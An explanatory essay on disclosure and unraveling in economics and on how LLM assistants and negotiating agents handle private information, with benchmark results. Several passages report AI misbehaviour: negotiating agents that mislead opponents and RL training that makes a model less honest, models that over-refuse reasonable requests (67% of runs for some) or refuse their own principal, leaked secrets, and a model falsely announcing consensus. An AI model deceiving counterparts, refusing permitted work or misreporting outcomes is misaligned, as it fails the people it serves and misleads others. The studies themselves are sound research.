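People who can prove what they know don't need others to trust their word. They may also have to show their proof, because others will draw conclusions if they stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981.

Suppose Bob is selling Alice some equipment. It is worth $30,000, $60,000 or $90,000 to her, and she thinks the three values are equally likely. Bob has a certificate of its value. He can show it or withhold it, but he can't forge one. Alice pays what she expects the equipment to be worth.

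1. If Bob always withheld the certificate, Alice would pay the average, $60,000. A Bob with a $90,000 certificate does better by showing it.
2. Alice therefore takes silence to mean that the value is $30,000 or $60,000, and she pays $45,000. A Bob with a $60,000 certificate now does better by showing it.
3. Only a Bob with a $30,000 certificate has any reason to stay silent, so Alice pays $30,000 if she sees nothing.

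Each step requires another level of knowledge. Alice offers $45,000 only if she knows that Bob would show a $90,000 certificate. Bob shows a $60,000 certificate only if he expects her to reason this way, and Alice draws the conclusion in step 3 only if she knows that he expects this. With more possible values, the argument needs more levels.

Unraveling also requires common knowledge that Bob has a certificate, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. Suppose that, whatever the equipment is worth, there is a 50% chance he has none. Bob would show a certificate for $60,000 or $90,000, so if he shows nothing, he has either a $30,000 certificate or no certificate. Alice then pays $52,500, and Bob gains $22,500 by hiding a $30,000 certificate. If Alice and Bob agreed to it in advance, the assistant could restart the unraveling by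 announcing whether a certificate exists, without saying what is in it.

The cost of proof can also stop unraveling. If proving the value costs Bob $20,000, he still does it when the equipment is worth $90,000. But if it is worth $60,000, he would keep only $40,000 after paying for the proof, so he stays silent and gets $45,000. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two problems in one model by treating a lack of evidence as an infinite cost. It also shows that unraveling can continue despite costs, for instance when very bad outcomes are common enough. If the worst equipment were worth nothing, silence would bring Bob only $30,000 in step 2, so he would pay to prove that his was worth $60,000.

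Unraveling also fails when the other person can exploit the proof. Suppose Alice wants to buy Bob's time slot, which is worth nothing to him, and he sets a take-it-or-leave-it price. If she proves that the slot is worth $400 to her, he charges $400 and she gains nothing. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, prove that in such settings almost any outcome is possible in equilibrium, from full disclosure to none.

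Partial proof can be better for both people than no proof. Suppose a slot is worth $400 to Alice, but Bob knows only that its value to her is between $0 and $1,000, with every value equally likely. He charges $500 and she declines. If she proves only that it is worth less than $500 to her, he charges $250, and she buys it and gains $150. But some evidence can't be divided so that it proves only this much.

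### Disclosure with conditions attached

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what AI systems could achieve if they could read each other's programs and reveal a secret only to a program that will not exploit it.

In their example, two countries are on the verge of war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and country 2 accepts it or fights. Suppose, for illustration, that country 2 would win with probability 60% if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, and that a war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. Country 1 thinks country 2 has only a 20% chance of being strong, so it offers 20% of the territory, which is just enough for a weak country 2 to accept. A strong country 2 expects 60 − 10 = 50% from fighting, so it goes to war.

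Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 50% and attack the weak point. If the attack did damage worth 20%, a strong country 2 would end up with 30%. That is less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

Now suppose each country acts through a program that the other can read. Country 2's program opens the country to inspection only if country 1's program is committed to giving a strong opponent 55% and not exploiting the weak point. A strong country 2 gets 55% instead of 50%. Country 1 keeps 45%, more than the 30% it could expect from fighting a strong opponent. A weak country 2 would also like 55%, but it cannot pass the inspection.

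DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each party, whatever its private information, at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to leave it as badly off as possible. These outcomes include efficient trades that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when people can only make claims nobody can check. The proof assumes that the parties share a prior about each other's private information, can prove what they know, can condition their programs on one another, and share a trustworthy source of random numbers.

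The programs need the random numbers partly to avoid an endless loop. Alice's program must simulate Bob's to predict it, but his program is simulating hers, and so on. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution gives each level of the simulation a small chance of cooperating without any further checks. If this chance is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff.

The theorem doesn't determine which of many possible outcomes will occur, so a program that insists on 55% could still end up at war with one that offers 52%. The parties must also know that the programs they have read are the ones running. Reading a program might expose its owner's secrets, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the AI systems in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other fully, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another party's program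 had refused to disclose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal that AI systems could not yet meet. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that it may be impractical to make AI systems reveal their source code. Readable code also does not guarantee good behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports both cooperation and deception in experiments where language models could inspect each other's programs.

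### Negotiating inside secure hardware

Ordinary computer chips can already provide something like the secure box, called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a chip that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an old problem in the sale of ideas. An investor won't pay for an invention before seeing it, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. Suppose Alice has an invention that would be worth $1 million with Bob's investment and $400,000 without it. If she can't protect the invention, she tells him nothing and develops it alone.

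With secure hardware, Alice and Bob each send an AI agent into the protected area, and Bob sets a spending limit for his agent. Alice's agent reveals the whole invention, and the two agents negotiate. If both accept a price, the hardware releases the invention to Bob and the money to Alice. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything. In the model, Alice and Bob split the $600,000 gain equally, so Bob pays $700,000 and each is $300,000 better off than without a deal.

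Alice could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let her prove a single fact about the invention without revealing anything else. But Bob might not know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol and buys it thinking it is a forklift, when it is actually an elephant. An agent that sees the whole invention would avoid this mistake.

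The hardware is safe only while breaking into it costs more than the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need a number of them to collude. The safe value then depends on that number, on the chance of catching a breach and on the penalty. For a more valuable invention, Alice should reveal only part. Mistakes by the agents matter less than one might expect. In one case, Bob still gains on average with random payment errors up to 50% larger if his agent has a spending limit. (Several of the paper's authors work for an investment firm or blockchain companies.)

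### Promising to forget

Deleting a failed negotiation is a form of forgetting. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies what else people could do if their AI systems could forget things and others could see that they had. In its version of the war problem, each side sends a general to inspect the other's base. The generals negotiate a settlement and then forget what they saw, so neither side can use it in a later attack. The settlement still reveals some information, because terms that are generous to the other side show that it is strong.

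Forgetting can also replace a promise. Suppose a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days, and is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. A shop that remembers the first day will charge more on the second if the customer bought. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day. In equilibrium the shop charges $0.30 on the first day, then $0.60 if the customer bought and $0.30 if not, and it earns an average of $0.45 over the two days. A shop that is known to forget charges $0.50 both days and earns an average of $0.50.

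Schlegel and Sun use the example to show that forgetting helps the shop but hurts the customer. The customer's average gain over the two days falls from $0.325 to $0.25, and the combined gain of the shop and customer falls by $0.025. An assistant that serves both buyers and sellers should therefore not assume that credible forgetting benefits both.

Forgetting has an effect only if the other party knows about it. If the customer suspects that the shop has kept a copy of its records, he will still hold back. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, but secure hardware might let an AI system do so.

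### Can language models tell when it is safe to talk?

Secure hardware is of little use if the agents running inside it don't respond sensibly to evidence about it. A language model runs the same way on an ordinary server as in a protected area, so it has to rely on its instructions and tools to work out which one it is in.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models on this. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question about the invention. Another model scored how much each answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Each model did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four situations, making 2,000 runs in all.

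| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.303 |
| They are secure, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| They are secure, and a check confirms it | 0.468 |
| They are secure, but the check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they were only told that their surroundings were secure. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The other three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by about 71%. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models could recognise danger but not reliably recognise safety.

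The models' caution after a successful check is easier to defend than this suggests. The experiment did not use real secure hardware, and the check was a tool that returned "true" or "false", so the models could not verify the result. The 47% rise in disclosure after the bare claim is a bigger concern, because a dishonest operator could make the same claim. A safer design would have ordinary software verify the hardware's signature before giving the model any secrets, so that the model doesn't have to judge the evidence.

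### What people must already know

Each remedy replaces one need for common knowledge with another.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What must already be common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | Not knowing what others know | Who receives it, and that the assistant is reliable |
| Mediator | Private information | The rule, and that the assistant follows it |
| Voluntary proof | Private information | That the evidence exists and nobody can fake it |
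| Conditional disclosure | Private information | The prior, and which programs are really running |
| Secure hardware | Private information | The program inside, and that the hardware is secure |
| Credible forgetting | Fear of how others will use information later | That the deletion happened and no copy survives |

Most of the entries in the last column are lasting facts about the system. An operator can publish the assistant's rules and code once, in front of all its principals and before any dispute arises, and let outsiders check that the assistant runs them. This is much easier than establishing common knowledge of every new report about the supplier. The common prior that conditional disclosure requires is harder to establish this way, because publishing a prior doesn't make anyone believe it.

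People can sometimes manage with less than the table lists. Suppose Alice isn't sure that the hardware is secure. If it is, she gets $700,000 for her invention. If it isn't, Bob takes the invention and she gets nothing. Using the hardware is better for her than keeping her $400,000 if she thinks the chance that it is secure is more than 4/7 (about 57%). She doesn't need to know whether Bob trusts it too, because if he refuses to take part, she has revealed nothing and still has her $400,000. Handing over half of a task was different, because anyone who did so alone made a loss.

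## How do current AI systems handle people who know different things?

An assistant can run on secure hardware under published rules and still do its job badly. Researchers have begun to test how well language models serve people with different information, in two kinds of arrangement. In the first, Alice and Bob share one assistant, which is multi-principal in the strict sense and has to decide whose instructions to follow and what to tell each person. In the second, each has their own agent, an AI system that acts for one of them and deals with the other's agent. Each agent has to keep its principal's secrets and cope with an opponent that may be misleading it.

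### One assistant with several users

Developers have mostly trained language models to serve one person at a time. The usual chat format has one user role, and training commonly reduces everybody's preferences to one score. When several people write to the same assistant, their messages typically share that role, with names attached.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models under these conditions with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. Their formal model resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum. The assistant should choose the action a that maximises

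w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a),

where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, given that user's private information and rank, and wᵢ is the user's weight. It may choose only actions that the organisation's rules allow, and these rules determine whose instructions come first and who may see what. The assistant doesn't have to work out the weights, because the benchmark fixes them.

In one task, people give conflicting instructions and the assistant should follow the instructions of whoever has the most authority. If a chief executive wants work on a new product stopped and an engineer wants help continuing it, the assistant should follow the chief executive's instructions. In another task, the assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database, from users who may pretend to have permission. In the third, it schedules a meeting for people who may not say when they are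 free unless asked. A language model plays the users in the last two tasks.

The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models. Usefulness measures how well a model served people who had a right to the confidential information.

| Model | Choosing the right instructions | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
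| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Scheduling was the hardest task, and GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate of the 26 models, at 80.1%. Its success rate was 85.2% when users stated their constraints at the start, but 75.0% when they disclosed some only if asked. Weaker models often failed to ask. In one case, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus although a participant had said the time was impossible.

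However, the main difficulty may be keeping track of separate people rather than missing information, as Yang and colleagues conclude. When they kept everybody's calendar the same but had a single organiser answer for the whole group, the success rates of four older models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Some of the trouble may have come from the simulated people, though, because success rates fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them. Real colleagues could be easier or harder to schedule, so the 80.1% is useful mainly for comparing models.

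The confidential information created a conflict between privacy and usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret but often failed people who were entitled to an answer, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 served them better but leaked more. GLM-5.3 scored above 90 on both, so a model can do well at one without sacrificing the other. Privacy also declined as conversations went on, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Average scores can make leaks look rarer than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored about 78 on privacy at the end, but it had leaked something in 36% of conversations.

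An assistant that leaks information this way also couldn't mediate when its recommendations must stay private, as they had to when Alice and Bob both wanted the same hour of its time. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model.

The instruction task has right answers only because the benchmark ranks every user. Alice and Bob are equal partners, so rank cannot determine whether their firm should change suppliers. Even when users were ranked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have relied partly on job titles. Its accuracy fell by 6.7 points when Yang and colleagues gave junior staff the final say and told the models so. Three other models showed no such effect.

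Muses-Bench doesn't test how an assistant combines different beliefs. Its users have different wishes, ranks and calendars, but don't assign different probabilities to the same fact. If Alice puts the supplier's chance of failing at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1, the formula gives the assistant no way to choose between their numbers. Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of whether models follow explicit policies, and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In the scheduling task, a meeting counts as a success if the time suits everyone, even if the participants don't know that the others are coming.

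A shared assistant could also help people who want the same thing but have different evidence. Suppose supplier A has three advantages, which Alice and Bob both know. Supplier B has four equally important ones, but Alice knows only two of them and Bob knows only the other two. Each counts three advantages for A and two for B, so they agree on A immediately, although B is better on their combined evidence.

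Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains, in a review of earlier experiments, that groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Alice and Bob might therefore never find their mistake by talking. An assistant could show them all seven facts if it asked each of them for everything they knew before either stated a preference.

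### One agent for each person

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real possessions. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent bargained on each employee's behalf without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

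Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting the company's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of its most powerful at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

The employees didn't know who had which model and didn't notice the difference. They rated both models' deals at about 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

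The agents also knew too little about their own principals. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought a snowboard identical to one its principal already owned. The volunteers were colleagues, so the market was probably friendlier than most. Researchers couldn't count the good trades the agents missed, because nobody could check what each item was worth to each person. They can count missed trades in simulated markets, where they choose the values themselves.

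### Does it help if the agents know more about each other?

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in simulated markets, usually with copies of the same model on every side. They told each agent to maximise its own gain and varied what the agents knew about each other.

Suppose the goods in one of these markets are slots of an assistant's time. Alice has two mornings and one afternoon, and Bob has one morning and two afternoons. An afternoon is worth $95 to Alice and a morning only $5. Bob slightly prefers mornings, valuing each at $55 and each afternoon at $45. If they swap her two mornings for his two afternoons, Alice gains $180 and Bob gains $20, for a total of $200, the highest possible.

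An agent can suggest this swap knowing only which kind of slot the other side prefers. But if Bob's agent knows Alice's exact values, it can see that she would accept a much worse deal, and it might offer one afternoon for both her mornings. Bob would then gain $65 and Alice $85, so their total gain would fall from $200 to $150.

Exact values lowered the total gains for some models and raised them for others. The table gives average gains as a share of the maximum.

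| Setting | Model | Agents know only rankings | Agents know exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |

In the trading game, Claude Sonnet 5 used the extra detail in exact values to find better trades than it found with rankings. GPT-6 Sol had few better trades left to find, and with exact values it made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but lowered the total gain. When Erdogan and colleagues increased the number of goods from two to ten, good trades became harder to find, and exact values then produced higher gains than rankings for nine of the ten models.

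In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each named a price once, and a buyer and seller could trade only if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Knowing the exact values led sellers to ask for more and most buyers to offer less, so worthwhile trades fell through. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, private information causes missed trades, but removing it doesn't guarantee that people will trade. Suppose Bob is selling a slot worth $40 to him and $100 to Alice, and both know this. Any price in between is an equilibrium if both name it, but they still have to choose the same one. If they can't talk first, she may offer $50 while he asks for $90, and they won't trade.

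In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller took turns sending two, four or six messages. Whoever sent the last message could only accept or reject, so the person who spoke first also made the last offer. Theory predicts that the first speaker should get nearly all the gains if both sides are selfish and know each other's values.

With two messages, GPT-5.1's results were close to this prediction. Its sellers took 97% of the gains when they started and less than 1% when they didn't. But models given the same information can reach very different deals. With six messages, sellers using Grok 4.7 still took 99% of the gains when they started, whereas agents using Claude Opus 5.5 split them almost equally. Each negotiation was separate, so the agents had no future dealings to protect.

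### Giving the information to a mediator

Exact values can help more when a mediator has them. In another experiment with four models, Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model and told it to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which each agent could accept or reject in private. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the results were close to the maximum. When it had only rankings or less, the agents did better by negotiating directly, because they could learn about each other as they talked. The mediator's goal, instructions and procedure all differed from the negotiators', so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who held the information.

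The researchers gave the mediator the true values, but a shared assistant would have to ask people for them. In the example with mornings and afternoons, Bob could falsely claim that an afternoon was worth $60 to him. If the mediator believed him, it would expect him to refuse the swap of two for two and would instead propose that he give one afternoon for two mornings, which raises his true gain from $20 to $65. The nearly perfect results therefore show what a mediator can achieve when people can't mislead it.

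Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediation in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. Their 164 participants played a seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Some had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. Both the AI and human mediators could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

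The AI mediator suggested a trade-off in 38% of its opportunities to do so, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It also seemed to produce better joint results in disputes where the two sides cared about different things, though the evidence fell just short of statistical significance. AI-mediated disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time, compared with 58% for human mediators and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

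### Keeping a principal's secrets

An agent can also give away information that its principal wanted to keep private. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called PrincipalBench. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000, and its principal has told it in confidence that she would accept $12,000. The buyer asks for her lowest price and then threatens to leave. An agent that tries to help whoever it is talking to may reveal the $12,000 figure.

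Li and Shi tested 13 models in 36 situations under three sets of instructions. A model failed if it leaked a secret, gave in to pressure or refused a reasonable request. Nine models failed at most about 20% of the time, and one failed 46% of the time. The other three, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed between 54% and 75% of the time, mostly because they refused too much. They leaked secrets in only 3% of runs but refused reasonable requests in 67%. For example, a model might refuse to summarise its principal's own notes for her.

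Knowing who is speaking matters for a personal agent as well as a shared one. Li and Shi prompted an agent to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger. In 9 of 12 test cases, the agent refused its own principal's requests because it mistook her for the stranger. Labelling each message with the person the agent was talking to reduced this to 3 cases.

Li and Shi argue that agents face an unavoidable trade-off between leaking and refusing too much, because five attempts to reduce both at once failed. Those attempts mostly involved small models, however, and GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench suggest that some models can do well at both. Language models also played the other side in PrincipalBench, and people may be better at extracting secrets. (Li works for Pine AI, a company that provides agents of this kind.)

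### Who gains from knowing more?

Agents may also mislead each other to protect what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as a bag of rice. Each agent had a limit, the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. In some negotiations, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and a range for its opponent's.

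With all five models, the uninformed side got most of the gains, although theory predicts that the informed side will. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the gains as the buyer when only the seller knew both limits. The uninformed side made demanding offers, and the informed side moved towards them.

The informed agents did try to deceive the other side, but they gained little from it. Another language model rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even at their own expense). They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

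For every model, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, but this was an easy case because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. For rice, the seller's limit was always at most $2.10 and the buyer's at least $2.10, so a posted price of $2.10 would have produced a deal every time without either side revealing its limit.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit in negotiations. The model got better prices but became less honest, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points when it was the seller. One trained seller charged more on average than the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, which accepted anyway. When the model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. The agents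 had no memory of earlier negotiations, so lying could not damage their reputations.

The effects of training depend on what it rewards. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, first trained models to imitate examples of bargaining. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but lost some of the increase in the models' share, because the reward did not teach them when to walk away.

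Hard bargaining doesn't always lead to fewer deals, though. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, the most successful model opened with extreme offers and then made measured concessions. It got both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Even the strongest agents missed some worthwhile trades, as one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

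Language models agree readily on contracts, as they do in debates. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer had private information about demand. Nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 predicted in equilibrium. This delay lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how much waiting reduces their value. In practice, the loss could be much smaller for agents that exchange messages in seconds.

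The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Ordinary software could check each contract for a loss before an agent signs it.

In Project Deal, more capable agents got better terms. Liang and Xu found the same when they paired a stronger and a weaker model from OpenAI. But when the best models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, despite being highly capable.

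Liang and Xu, like Miceli-Barone and colleagues, told their agents the true probabilities of whatever the agents could not see. The agents therefore began with a correct common prior, which agents from different developers might not have. These experiments can't show what would happen if the priors differed, as in Clifton's example of a threat that one side wrongly took for a bluff.
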